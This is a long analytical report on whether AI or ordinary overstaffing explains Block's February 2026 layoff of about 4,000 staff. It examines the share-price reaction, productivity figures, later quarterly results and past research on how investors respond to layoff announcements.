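Apollo had bad news of its own. A lending fund it manages, MidCap Financial (2026), reported on 26 February that the value of its assets per share had fallen 3.3% in a quarter, and lowered its dividend to 31 cents. Private Equity Wire's *Apollo marks down credit fund as loan stress emerges* gives the previous dividend as 38 cents. MidCap Financial blamed a handful of mostly older investments, and said software made up only 11.4% of its portfolio.

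In the invented example, the vendor's owner loses money before the lender does. If fear of AI had been the main cause of the falls on 27 February, we would expect lenders' shares to fall less than software shares, or perhaps somewhat more if the lender had itself borrowed heavily. Apollo fell more than six times as much as the software fund. MFS and MidCap Financial explain most of Apollo's fall better than fear of AI does.

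Blue Owl's fall is harder to explain. Reports on MFS don't list it among the lenders, and investors had been selling it for weeks because of its software loans. But it had also recently restricted withdrawals from one of its funds, so any new scare about private credit was likely to hurt it. The day's trading also suggests that private credit played a part. Blue Owl was down 4.3% when the software fund was down 2.5%. By the close, the software fund had recovered about half its loss, while Blue Owl's loss had grown to 6%.

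Inflation probably played a smaller part. Producer prices rose 0.5% in January, against a forecast of 0.3%, which made an early cut in interest rates less likely. Expensive borrowing discourages takeovers, which earn banks such as Goldman Sachs large fees. But if inflation had been investors' main worry, the yield on ten-year government bonds should have risen. Instead it fell from 4.02% to 3.96%, evidently because investors were buying bonds for safety.

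Tension between the United States and Iran pushed oil up 2.8%, which hurt airline shares, and United Airlines lost 8.7%. Higher oil prices don't explain why software companies or lenders did worse than the rest of the market.

Nvidia's fall can't have started with Block, because Nvidia's shares had already dropped 5.5% on Thursday. That was their worst day since the previous year, and most other American shares rose, according to CommBank's *Nvidia recoil drags Wall Street lower* (2026). Companies that replace staff with AI should, if anything, need more of Nvidia's chips. Investors were instead worried about whether the companies buying the chips would ever earn back what they were spending. If Nvidia made up about 7% of the S&P 500, its 4.2% loss on Friday took about 0.3 percentage points off the index, most of the day's fall.

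This leaves software shares as the ones Block's news most plausibly affected, and the effect was small. The software fund, which had already lost about 22% since January, did 0.9 points worse than the market that day. Some of that gap had other causes, since investors were still reacting to a month of product launches from AI companies. Salesforce fell 2.3%, but it had gained 4% on Thursday after good results, so its shares ended the week's last two sessions about 1.6% higher.

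It is less clear whether investors were right to fear for the lenders. In March, BIS researchers found that listed lending funds with many software loans had done about 5 percentage points worse since October than funds with few. *AI disruption in private credit*, a BIS study published in July, found that shareholders had not priced software exposure differently, which is hard to reconcile with the March result. It also found that uncertainty about AI's effect on borrowers' revenue had not yet affected the loans themselves.

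## Whether AI was the reason for Block's cuts

Block's share price rose mostly because investors expected lower costs, and the value of those savings depends on whether, and why, Block could do without 4,000 people. If AI had taken over their work, Block could keep growing with a small staff and perhaps shrink further as the tools improved. Competitors can buy the same AI models, though, so they might make the same savings and then cut their prices. If Block simply had too many people, competitors can't easily copy the savings, but Block can make them only once. The worst case for shareholders is that Block used AI only as a label for the cuts and still needed the 4,000 people. Costs would then fall at once, but revenue would suffer later as products and customer service got worse.

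Investors could buy the shares without deciding whether AI was the reason for the cuts. Two days after the announcement, the technology writer Om Malik wrote in *Block & Tackle* (Malik, 2026) that investors were rewarding the cut itself and had no interest in Block's vision of AI. Brett Horn, an analyst at Morningstar, kept his fair value estimate for the shares at $83. Estrada (2026), in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*, reports his view that the long-term effect of "betting on AI productivity gains" was uncertain.

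### Management's case for AI

Much of Block's case relies on Goose, an AI agent that the company built for its own staff. Goose uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write code, draft emails and do routine tasks. Ahuja said in early March that Block had been using Goose internally for about 18 months, or since around September 2024 (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). Her main example was a model for judging lending risk, which had previously taken a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time.

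Dorsey said in *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, that the decisive change came in December 2025. Sequoia partner Roelof Botha sits on Block's board. According to Dorsey, AI models had already been good at prototypes and new projects, but that month they became able to understand large, old code bases like Block's. He said his executives tried the tools over the holidays and all came back agreeing that they would not build a company of Block's size or structure if they were starting again.

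They then worked out the smallest number of people who could keep the services running, satisfy regulators, and meet Block's growth targets while rebuilding the company around AI. They added some spare capacity in case they made mistakes, and Dorsey said they did make mistakes. They went from considering the cuts to making them in less than three weeks.

Ahuja called the change "a two-year journey" and said it was not an overnight decision. Both accounts can be true if Block spent two years automating its work and then three weeks deciding on the cuts. But three weeks is a short time to check whether software can replace two fifths of a company's staff. Asking how few people Block needed also can't show that AI was responsible, since any overstaffed company that asked would arrive at a smaller number.

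Block's growing profits count against one ordinary explanation for the cuts, that the company was short of money. They don't rule out overstaffing, because a company can have too many employees and still grow. A commentator in UVA Darden's *Is AI the Strategy—or the Scapegoat—Behind Block’s 40% Layoff?* (2026) rejects the idea that tech companies are too big, because none of the five large ones where they had worked seemed bloated to them. One person's impression is weak evidence about Block.

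The best number management has offered is Ahuja's figure of over 40% more code shipped per engineer. To get the same output from 6,000 people as from 10,205, each person has to do about 70% more work. If output per person had risen 40% in every department, Block could have kept its total output constant with about 7,290 people, which would account for roughly 2,900 of the 4,200 job cuts.

This is generous to the AI explanation, because lawyers and salespeople don't ship code, and more code doesn't always mean more useful software. Average output per engineer would also rise if Block had dismissed its least productive engineers, with or without AI. On the earnings call, Ahuja said that some automation projects were nearly complete and others less mature, and that the long-term effect would depend on "thoughtful implementation at scale".

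### Pandemic hiring and the earlier layoffs

Sceptics first point to how fast Block had grown. The table combines year-end headcounts from TickerLeague, a stock-data site, with the gross profit Block reported for each year. The last row uses Block's February forecast and its planned headcount.

| Year | Employees at year end | Gross profit | Gross profit per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 3,835 | $1.89 billion | $493,000 |
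| 2020 | 5,477 | $2.73 billion | $498,000 |
| 2021 | 8,521 | $4.42 billion | $519,000 |
| 2022 | 12,428 | $5.99 billion | $482,000 |
| 2023 | 12,985 | $7.50 billion | $578,000 |
| 2024 | 11,372 | $8.89 billion | $782,000 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | $10.36 billion | $1,015,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 6,000 | $12.20 billion | $2,033,000 |

Block's headcount grew 3.2-fold between 2019 and 2022. Malik attributes a large part of the increase to its purchase of Afterpay, a buy-now-pay-later company, in January 2022. His statement that the workforce nearly quadrupled while revenue did not is misleading, because revenue grew slightly faster than headcount. Gross profit grew at roughly the same rate as headcount, so the stronger criticism is that Block tripled in size without becoming more efficient, whereas software companies usually hope to serve more customers without hiring in proportion.

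Block began to shrink well before it gave AI as a reason. In November 2023 it capped its workforce at 12,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*. It stayed below the cap in 2024 by managing performance, merging duplicate teams and doing fewer things. Headcount fell 12% that year and another 10% in 2025, a total of 2,780 people. DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* reports that February 2026 was the first time Block had blamed AI for a round of layoffs.

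Another ordinary round of layoffs was already under way that month. By 7 February, when Mascarenhas and Mason reported that up to 10% of the staff might be laid off, Block had been warning hundreds of people in their annual performance reviews that they could lose their jobs. It was also still trying to integrate Cash App with Square. If Dorsey is right that the larger cut took less than three weeks to plan, he and his executives began considering it no earlier than 5 February, so the performance cuts were probably a separate plan that the larger one replaced.

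Dorsey had also given staff a reason other than AI for cuts. Malik quotes him telling a company-wide meeting in February that a sizable portion of them had been "phoning it in". If so, Block could have let some of those employees go without needing software to replace them.

### What former employees say

Aaron Zamost, who ran communications, policy and personnel at Square from 2015 to 2020, blames turf wars between executives for duplicate teams across the company. In *I Worked for Block. Its A.I. Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem*, Zamost (2026) says the earlier layoffs were meant to fix this. Former colleagues told him that the February cuts had shrunk the policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles, which looked to him like ordinary cost management. He left years before Goose existed, so he has no first-hand knowledge of what Block's AI tools could do. He doesn't claim to know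 whether AI was the reason for the cuts, and writes that even Block doesn't know.

Jason Karsh, another former employee, was more certain. Tangermann, in *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real Story About Block’s AI Layoffs*, quotes him calling the cuts "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume". The same article quotes Dan Dolev, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, who thought the vast majority of the layoffs were probably not due to AI.

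*Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (Bersin, 2026) cites Business Insider's interviews with seven employees, none of whom knew precisely how Block's transformation would work. Those seven may not be typical of the company's 10,000 employees, and executives had kept the decision to a very small group.

Block also laid off people who worked on AI. Debbie O'Brien, who worked on Goose, had joined only weeks earlier to help software developers use AI agents. Her dismissal fits Dorsey's account of a sudden decision, since a company that had planned the cuts for months would have had little reason to hire her. It doesn't show that Block had lost interest in AI, because her job was in developer relations and she described the Goose team as moving very fast.

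### Dorsey's reply

Within hours, Dorsey conceded on X that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he had mistakenly built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said he had corrected this in mid-2024. But he argued that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" Block had taken on by expanding into lending, banking and buy-now-pay-later. He also said Block was aiming for more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, four times its pre-pandemic level.

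If the fix was complete by mid-2024, over-hiring can't easily explain a much larger cut in 2026. But merging two management structures doesn't immediately remove all duplicate jobs beneath them, and Block was still integrating the two businesses in February 2026.

Dorsey later put more emphasis on management. On 31 March he and Botha published an essay arguing that companies have layers of managers mainly to pass information up and down. Their alternative was an AI "world model" that any employee could consult, built from a record of the company's decisions, plans and progress (Munis, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, 2026). On the podcast, Dorsey said that at most five people now stood between him and any employee, and that he wanted to reduce this to two or three within the year. He described the change as structural, not as "a productivity thing".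 In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) still reported his explanation that the old chain of command had slowed the flow of information.

This argument is different from the one about engineers writing more code, and it can't explain most of the cuts by itself. If Block's managers had an average of seven direct reports each, about 1,460 of its 10,205 employees were managers. Dismissing all of them would have accounted for only about a third of the job losses.

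The new system was not ready to replace the managers Block dismissed. Dorsey and Botha wrote that Block was in the early stages and that parts of the plan would probably break before they worked. Dorsey also called the predictive side of the world model a research bet. So Block dismissed these managers because it expected AI to do their work, before AI was fully doing it.

### Testing the explanations with gross profit per employee

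Ahuja told those who suspected that ordinary over-hiring had led to the cuts to "look at the data." She pointed out that gross profit per employee had stayed near $500,000 while Block expanded, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

The forecast doubling of gross profit per employee in 2026 is poor evidence that AI was the reason for the cuts, because most of it follows from the layoffs themselves. Dividing the same gross profit among 6,000 people instead of 10,205 multiplies the figure by 1.70, and the forecast growth in gross profit multiplies it by another 1.18, for a combined factor of 2.0. The result would be the same whether software had replaced the departed staff or Block had never needed them.

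(Malik says the guidance requires each remaining employee to produce 2.6 times as much as in 2025. That matches the increase in adjusted operating income per employee, which rises faster because Block no longer pays the people it dismissed. It overstates how much more work each person has to do.)

If AI had caused the rise in gross profit per employee, growth should have started or sped up once the tools became good. But the figure rose 35% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Goose was in use for only about the last four months of 2024, and Dorsey himself dates the big advance in AI models to December 2025. The timing fits the limit on headcount better. The Decoder reports Dorsey saying that gross profit per employee had stagnated at around $500,000 from 2019 to 2024, which obscures the earlier growth. It was already well over $700,000 by the end of 2024, according to both Ahuja's figures and the table.

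The same figures also weaken the sceptics' argument that Block was correcting its pandemic overhiring. Block earned twice as much gross profit per employee in 2025 as in 2019, or about 60% more after inflation, so it was no longer overstaffed by its 2019 standard. Most of the evidence for overhiring is about the company in 2022 or 2023, before its workforce shrank by a fifth.

Malik argues that Block was still inefficient compared with PayPal and Adyen, two other payments companies. Block kept 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit as operating income, against 41 cents at PayPal and 53 cents at Adyen, and it earned less operating income per employee than either. But his figures imply gross profit of about $656,000 per employee at PayPal and $530,000 at Adyen, far below Block's $1,015,000. Block's low margin therefore doesn't show that it had too many people for the size of its business,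 and could just as well reflect high pay, marketing or loan losses. Malik also mentions a $68.1 million company party in September 2025, which suggests lax spending but was less than 1% of annual operating costs.

Lending complicates all these comparisons. Block lent consumers 69% more in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, and issuing more loans through an app requires few extra staff. Since gross profit is measured before expected loan losses, gross profit per employee would have risen as lending grew even if nobody had worked any faster.

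The explanations' predictions should differ more after 2026. In the invented example below, Block meets its 2026 forecast in every case, and the cases differ only in 2027.

| Explanation | Assumption for 2027 | Gross profit per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does the work | Gross profit grows 15%, no extra staff | $2.34 million |
| The staff were surplus | Gross profit grows 15%, staff also grow 15% | $2.03 million |
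| AI was only a label | Gross profit grows 5%, Block rehires 1,500 people | $1.71 million |

The middle row is for the case where Block again needs to hire in step with its growth, as it did between 2019 and 2022. Fast growth in lending could raise that row's figures towards those in the row above, so even two years of results might not show whether Block cut jobs because of AI or because it had surplus staff. The results would be more likely to show that Block had cut too many jobs.

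### What outsiders can establish

Block would probably have shed some staff in 2026 even if AI had not advanced. At the pace of the previous two years, it would have lost between 1,000 and 1,300 people, about the same as the 10% that Mascarenhas and Mason reported. That leaves roughly 3,000 job cuts unexplained. Better AI tools are the obvious possible explanation, and the sceptics offer no other convincing reason for cutting so many people at that moment, except that Dorsey may have wanted to impress investors.

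Yet the measured productivity gains were too small to make up for the lost staff. If 10% of the staff had been surplus and everyone else had become 40% more productive, Block would still have needed about 6,560 people to maintain its output, and more to grow. It must have been counting on further improvements in AI, deeper savings from reorganisation, or harder work from those who stayed. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more to do in the near term. In its annual report, Block warned that heavier workloads could lead to more errors and that its AI tools might not perform as expected.

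The cuts therefore most likely had more than one cause, with AI affecting the size and timing of a reduction that had begun in 2024. Much of AI's influence came from a bet on what the tools would soon be able to do. If Dorsey made that bet sincerely, this part of the cuts was not AI washing, even if the bet turns out badly. Zamost is sceptical of the official story but says Dorsey habitually makes large bets on early signals, including bitcoin and closing Block's offices early in the pandemic.

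Outsiders can't tell how many of the 4,000 jobs were cut for each of these causes. They would need to know which jobs Block cut, what the people in them did, and which of those tasks AI now performs. Block's notice to the regulator gives only a total for the whole company. Former employees can describe their own teams, but few saw how the executives decided how many jobs to cut.

Even Block's headcount is hard to follow from outside. *How many employees does Block have?*, by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, gave an estimate within 3% of Block's figure at the end of 2025. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 8,457, when Block had planned to be close to 6,000. Some of the difference may be people who were still serving out their notice or had not yet updated their online profiles. Block's 2026 gross profit forecast works out to $1.44 million per employee using Revelio's estimate,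 compared with $2.03 million using a headcount of 6,000.

Rehiring might eventually be a better clue, but only if Block refills the jobs it cut. Ahuja said in March that Block had no hard limit on headcount and that she expected to keep hiring salespeople and AI engineers.

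## How Block's profits and shares fared after February

Block beat its own profit forecast in each of the first three quarters of 2026 and raised its full-year forecast each time. By early November its shares were more than 50% above their price just before the layoff announcement, so the February gain had grown.

The figures below for the first two quarters come from Block's May shareholder letter and its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The third-quarter adjusted earnings come from *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026), and that quarter's gross and net profit come from *Block* (SmartArena, 2026), a Slovak market report.

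| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross profit | $2.91 billion | $3.17 billion | $3.24 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| Adjusted operating income | $728 million | $864 million | $923 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.85 | $1.02 | $1.13 |
| Block's forecast of those earnings | $0.67 | $0.86 | $1.02 |
| Net profit or loss | −$309 million | $89 million | $566 million |

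Analysts were hardly more optimistic than Block. Their consensus forecast for adjusted earnings per share was 87 cents for the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026), and $1.03 for the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

The biggest surprise was first-quarter operating income, which was $128 million above Block's forecast, though Ahuja had expected only modest help from the cuts that quarter. Gross profit was $109 million above forecast. At 37%, the rate in Block's plan before the layoffs, that would have added only about $40 million to operating income. Costs must therefore have been lower than planned, and some of the savings from the layoffs probably arrived early.

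Under standard accounting, Block's net profit for the first nine months fell 71% from a year earlier to about $346 million, while its adjusted operating income rose 68%. Most of the difference comes from about $1.65 billion of charges that the adjusted figure leaves out. The February layoffs account for $495 million of these charges, near the top of Block's original estimate, and most of the rest was for legal cases. Net profit also included a $173 million loss on Block's own bitcoin in the first quarter and a $230 million gain in the third.

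### Why the shares fell in August and jumped in November

Block's shares fell almost 2% in after-hours trading on 5 August, although the company had just beaten the consensus by 15 cents a share. The next day Google Finance showed its German listing down 5.4% by late afternoon, after touching a 12-month high earlier in the session. (The German figure also includes some New York trading from before the results, and any change in the exchange rate.)

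A likely reason is that Block had raised its full-year forecast by little more than the amount by which its earnings had already beaten its quarterly forecasts. The table compares each quarter's adjusted operating income with Block's forecast for that quarter and gives the increase in the full-year forecast.

| Results published | Amount above the quarter's forecast | Increase in the full-year forecast |
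| --- | --- | --- |
| May | $128 million | $140 million |
| August | $124 million | $130 million |
| November | $48 million | $49 million |

In August, Block added only about $6 million to its forecast for the second half. It expected gross profit growth to slow from 25% in the second quarter to 18% in the third, and its guidance implied about 15% in the fourth. Its third-quarter earnings forecast of $1.02 a share was one cent above the consensus.

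The 87-cent consensus may also have understated what investors expected by August. Block had beaten its own guidance by 27% in May, so investors could reasonably have assumed that it would do so again. Those who had already bought shares in expectation of a good quarter needed better news about later quarters to justify a higher price. Investors also had reason to worry about the quality of the profit, since losses on loans and payments had nearly doubled in a year and net profit had dropped from $538 million to $89 million.

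With its November results, Block again raised its full-year forecast by almost exactly the amount it had just earned above plan, but this time the shares rose 15.3% to $87.63 the next day. The S&P 500 gained 1.6%, so the simple abnormal return was 13.7%, not far below the 17.2% on 27 February.

The obvious new item was Block's first forecast for 2027, in which it expects gross profit to grow 15% to $14.52 billion and adjusted operating income to grow 30% to $4.58 billion. Third-quarter growth also held up better than Block predicted in August, at 22% instead of 18%. Loan and payment losses rose 66%, a slower increase than the 99% in the second quarter and 195% in the first. SmartArena cautions that the jump can't be reliably attributed to one item in the results, and a settlement with the Justice Department that became public at about the same time may also have helped.

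| Date | Share price | Change since 26 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 February, before the announcement | $54.53 | |
| 27 February | $63.70 | +17% |
| 3 November, before the results | $76.00 | +39% |
| 4 November | $87.63 | +61% |
| About 6 November | $84.04 | +54% |

The 3 November price is calculated from the next day's rise, and the last price comes from InTickers' *Block, Inc. (XYZ) Stock Analysis*. A rising market may explain some of the gain since February. But even if the S&P 500 had gained 20% over the same months, Block's shares would have beaten it by more than 30 percentage points.

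The gain is much smaller when measured from an earlier high. The shares had reached $83 in the year before the announcement, so someone who bought at that price had made only about 1% by 6 November. Much of Block's rise in 2026 was a recovery from an unusually low price, so its one-year return could look poor in August despite a large gain since February.

Investors also seem to have been paying more for expected profit than for broader hopes about AI. At $87.63, the shares cost 21 times Block's latest forecast of 2026 earnings, $4.15 a share. That is well above the 17.4 times investors paid on 27 February, but by November the year was nearly over and they were looking at 2027. If earnings per share grow by the same 30% as operating income, they will reach about $5.40 in 2027, and the shares cost 16 times that. On this basis, investors were paying slightly less for each dollar of the coming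 year's profit than they had in February. Just after the layoffs, Morgan Stanley's analyst had forecast a similar figure for 2027, $5.19.

### More job cuts in November

On 4 November, the day the shares jumped, Block told some employees in Cash App and Square that it was eliminating their roles. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an entertainment site's summary of reporting by Business Insider, names the teams as customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. Block declined to comment and has not disclosed how many people lost their jobs, so the size of these cuts can't be compared with February's.

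In February, Dorsey chose one large round of layoffs to avoid repeated ones. Block considered that restructuring finished by the end of June, but it was cutting jobs again four months later. Its message to staff about the new cuts mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI. Investors probably gave the new cuts little weight because Block published no forecast of savings from them.

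Departing American employees could get three months of health premiums as part of their severance, down from six months of healthcare coverage in February.

The November cuts fit more than one explanation of the February ones. Block may have needed fewer people in those teams because AI tools had improved enough to handle more customer queries and fraud checks, or because it had left some surplus staff in place. The cuts are evidence against the idea that Block cut far too many jobs in February, at least in these three teams, because a company short of staff there would have been unlikely to dismiss more.

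Block expanded its field sales team in the first quarter, both in the United States and abroad, to sign up more shops and restaurants. This hiring was in a growing department, so it doesn't show whether Block refilled any of the jobs it had cut.

### Reliability and legal trouble

In May, Block reported that the rate of incidents after changes to its live software had fallen in the first quarter, by more than 70% from a year earlier and more than 40% from the previous quarter. The rate might have been expected to rise if Block had dismissed too many engineers. Most of the first quarter came before the layoffs, but Block said the rate had kept improving in the two months since.

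A lower rate doesn't mean fewer incidents if Block was also changing its software more often, and it was. It said code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times January's level by mid-April. Suppose Block had 40% fewer engineers, each making 2.5 times as many changes, and each change was 40% less likely to cause an incident. The number of incidents would then be 0.6 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the earlier number, a fall of only 10%. That would still be a good result for a much smaller team. The measure, which Block chose and published itself, covers only failures that follow a software change, so it wouldn't capture slow customer service or missed fraud.

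Fraud on Cash App has been Block's most expensive legal problem in 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *Cash App owner Block to pay $45M to settle fraud protection claims* that the company agreed in July to pay $45 million to settle claims by 46 states that it had failed to protect users from scams. Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe* describes a tentative agreement with the Justice Department, which had been investigating claims that Block ignored fraud on the app. The terms include a deferred prosecution agreement, which delays prosecution as long as the company meets agreed conditions. On 17 November Block also agreed in principle to pay investors about $442.5 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026).

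These cases almost certainly concern conduct from before the layoffs. The investors' lawsuit dates from January 2025 and covers people who bought shares between February 2020 and August 2024. Forty-six states are unlikely to have investigated and settled claims about the smaller workforce in little more than four months. The cost of these cases therefore isn't evidence that Block cut too deeply. It is also too small to undo the rise in the shares, since the Justice Department and investor settlements together come to about $2 a share.

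They do make the November cuts riskier. As part of the settlement with the states, Block promised to improve fraud prevention and customer support, and four months later it was cutting jobs in customer operations and risk operations. Software might let fewer people do that work better. If it doesn't, Block could face unhappy customers and would have to explain the failure to regulators who had accepted its promise.

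### What the higher profit can and cannot show

Block's accounts show that it saved money and that its business kept growing, although its total costs did not fall. In the second quarter, its operating costs, excluding restructuring, legal charges and some other items, were $2.32 billion, 16% more than a year earlier, despite its plan to employ about 40% fewer people.

The savings are easiest to see in product development, which includes most software engineering. In the second quarter, Block spent 16% less on it than a year earlier, which it attributed to lower staff costs after the February cuts. In the third quarter it spent $636 million, down 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. But Block was spending more on marketing, lending and computing. Sales and marketing costs rose 21% in the second quarter, and in May Block said that higher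 software and cloud costs had offset part of its savings on product developers.

The third quarter gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed:

| Change from the third quarter of 2025 | Effect on adjusted operating income |
| --- | --- |
| Higher gross profit | +$575 million |
| Higher losses on loans and payments | −$238 million |
| Lower costs of all other kinds | +$106 million |
| Total | +$443 million |

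On these figures, growth after loan losses accounts for about 75% of the increase in profit and lower costs for about 25%. The cost share understates the effect of the layoffs because Block spent some of its wage savings elsewhere. Baller Alert reports that Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If that is right, and Block would have earned the same gross profit with its old workforce, the layoffs account for about half of the $443 million increase in profit.

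The projected savings are also consistent with what investors seem to have paid for in February. The guidance then implied savings of about $670 million a year after new investment, and the projection is higher presumably because it leaves that investment out. Block now expects $1.93 billion of adjusted operating income in the second half of the year, when the smaller workforce should matter most. Ahuja's February timetable implied about $1.9 billion for the same period, so nearly all the improvement on Block's February forecast had come by the end of June.

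This is good evidence that Block can run its existing business with far fewer people for at least several months, but much weaker evidence that AI is doing their work. The Taiwanese report takes lower development costs and higher gross profit together as a sign that AI and automation are filling the gap. But Block would have reported the same results if the departed staff had been surplus, or had been working on products that would not have earned anything until 2028. Customers in 2026 are mostly paying for things that the larger workforce built. According to Adams, Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster than before. If so, the benefit should show up in later years' growth.

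Lending further weakens the link between staff and profit. Cash App's gross profit rose 27% in the third quarter while its monthly users rose only 4%, so most of the growth came from earning more per user. Much of that came from lending, which needs few extra staff with or without AI. Consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion.

Block can also lose money on these loans. Losses on loans and payments equaled about 19% of gross profit in the third quarter, up from 14% a year earlier. Ahuja told Reuters that repayment rates were strong, and Block attributes the higher losses mainly to the larger volume of loans. But the American economy was growing at its fastest pace in a year, so this much larger loan book has not yet been through a recession. A rise in defaults could sharply reduce profit even if every software tool worked as promised.

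The 2027 forecast also depends on keeping costs down. Block expects 56 cents of each additional dollar of gross profit to become operating income, compared with 37 cents in the 2026 plan it made before the layoffs. Some of the improvement comes from a full year of savings instead of a partial one. The rest requires Block to grow without hiring much or losing much more on loans.

Sales of Block's AI tools to other companies may eventually be better evidence of what those tools can do than Block's own profit. Outside customers have little reason to keep paying for software that doesn't save them work, and unlike Block, they don't have to justify its layoffs. Dorsey has launched Builderlab, a service that offers Block's internal tools to businesses. Owen Jennings, now chief operating officer, said in November that Block expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

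## Whether investors reward other layoffs, with and without AI as the reason

Block's 17.2% abnormal return was far from typical. From the 1970s through the 1990s, large American companies' shares fell by an average of about 0.3% relative to the market when news of their layoffs came out. For a company of Block's size, that would have been a loss of about $100 million in market value, whereas Block gained roughly $5.5 billion.

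The 0.3% figure comes from *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2008). Farber and Hallock searched the Wall Street Journal's index for every job cut between 1970 and 1999 at companies that had ever been in the Fortune 500. They matched 4,273 announcements to share prices and added up each company's abnormal returns over three days, from the day before the newspaper's report to the day after.

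They also list the results of earlier studies, including one by Worrell, Davidson and Sharma (1991) and a larger one by Hallock (1998). In *How Do Shareholders Respond to Downsizing?*, Capelle-Blancard and Couderc combined the results of 41 studies from 14 countries, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

| Study | Announcements | Period | Average three-day abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
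| Worrell, Davidson and Sharma | 194 | 1979–87 | −0.4% |
| Hallock | 1,287 | 1987–95 | −0.3% |
| Farber and Hallock, all years | 4,273 | 1970–99 | −0.32% |
| Farber and Hallock, 1970s | 1,529 | 1970–79 | −0.59% |
| Farber and Hallock, 1980s | 1,533 | 1980–89 | −0.24% |
| Farber and Hallock, 1990s | 1,211 | 1990–99 | −0.06% |
| Capelle-Blancard and Couderc | about 15,000 | 1970–2001 | about −0.2% |

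The average fall is small but unlikely to be chance. Farber and Hallock's estimate for the whole period is more than four standard errors below zero. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc could compare three-day results across all kinds of layoff for 36 studies, of which 14 found a significant fall and none found a significant rise. They also found signs that researchers and journals had favoured negative results. After they corrected for this, one of their estimates was no longer distinguishable from zero, but two other tests still pointed to a real effect.

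The fall in share prices after layoff announcements had almost disappeared by the 1990s. *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements* (Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro, 2016) examined 676 layoffs at S&P 500 companies between 1979 and 2010 and found that the average reaction turned negative again after 2000. It also cites an extension of Farber and Hallock's data to 2007, in which the reaction in the 2000s was not statistically different from the one in the 1970s.

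Individual reactions varied widely around these averages. In the sample used by Bordeman and colleagues, abnormal returns ranged from −29% to +27%, and in most years shares rose at more than 40% of the companies. Those companies were similar in size, debt and profitability to the ones whose shares fell, so an investor would have struggled to predict the reaction from the accounts.

Block cut about 41% of its workforce, far more than the 3% affected by the median layoff in the Bordeman sample. Bordeman and colleagues also excluded any layoff that came within five days of the company's quarterly results, because they could not separate the two pieces of news, so they would have excluded Block's.

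Farber and Hallock kept layoffs announced within ten days of a company's results in their sample and compared them with the rest. Shares fell by an average of only 0.02% for those layoffs, compared with 0.48% for the others. The averages for all layoffs therefore probably understate how badly investors took the job cuts themselves, because some companies reported good results at about the same time, which offset the reaction.

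### Efficiency cuts and cuts caused by weak demand

Investors have usually reacted better to layoffs when a company cites efficiency than when it cites weak sales. In *Layoff Announcements*, Palmon, Sun and Tang (1997) found significantly positive abnormal returns for companies that cited efficiency and significantly negative ones for companies that cited falling demand.

Other researchers make a similar distinction between "proactive" cuts, which a healthy company chooses to make, and "reactive" cuts, which a troubled company is forced to make. Abraham and Kim (2004), in *Layoff announcements and employment guarantee announcements*, studied 154 companies that announced layoffs in 1993 and 1994 and found that investors reacted worse to reactive cuts. Vivek Astvansh, a marketing professor, studied 30,905 American announcements and found that investors penalised only the reactive ones, according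 to Newswise's *IU researcher available to discuss how Twitter's investors may react*.

Researchers disagree about whether efficiency cuts raise the share price or merely avoid a fall. After adjusting for other features of the layoffs, Capelle-Blancard and Couderc estimate that returns were 1.7 percentage points higher for proactive cuts than for reactive ones. But the average return for proactive cuts was not significantly above zero in any decade. They also cite a study by Worrell and colleagues that found much larger effects, with a loss of 5.6% for companies in financial distress and a gain of 3.6% for those that were restructuring. Returns that large probably cover more than three days, so other news had more time to affect them.

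Farber and Hallock's data show how the reaction to each stated reason changed:

| Reason given | Share of layoffs, 1970s | Average return, 1970s | Share of layoffs, 1990s | Average return, 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak demand | 47% | −0.86% | 31% | −0.41% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | −0.11% | 24% | +0.20% |
| Costs | 14% | −0.87% | 22% | +0.29% |
| Plant closing | 8% | −0.04% | 8% | −1.50% |

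In the 1970s investors reacted as badly to layoffs attributed to cost-cutting as to those attributed to weak demand, but by the 1990s they viewed the cost-cutting ones slightly favourably. Companies were also giving the better-received reasons more often, but that shift accounts for only about 15% of the improvement in the average reaction. The other 85% came from milder reactions to layoffs with the same stated reason. Farber and Hallock could not explain why investors had become more tolerant.

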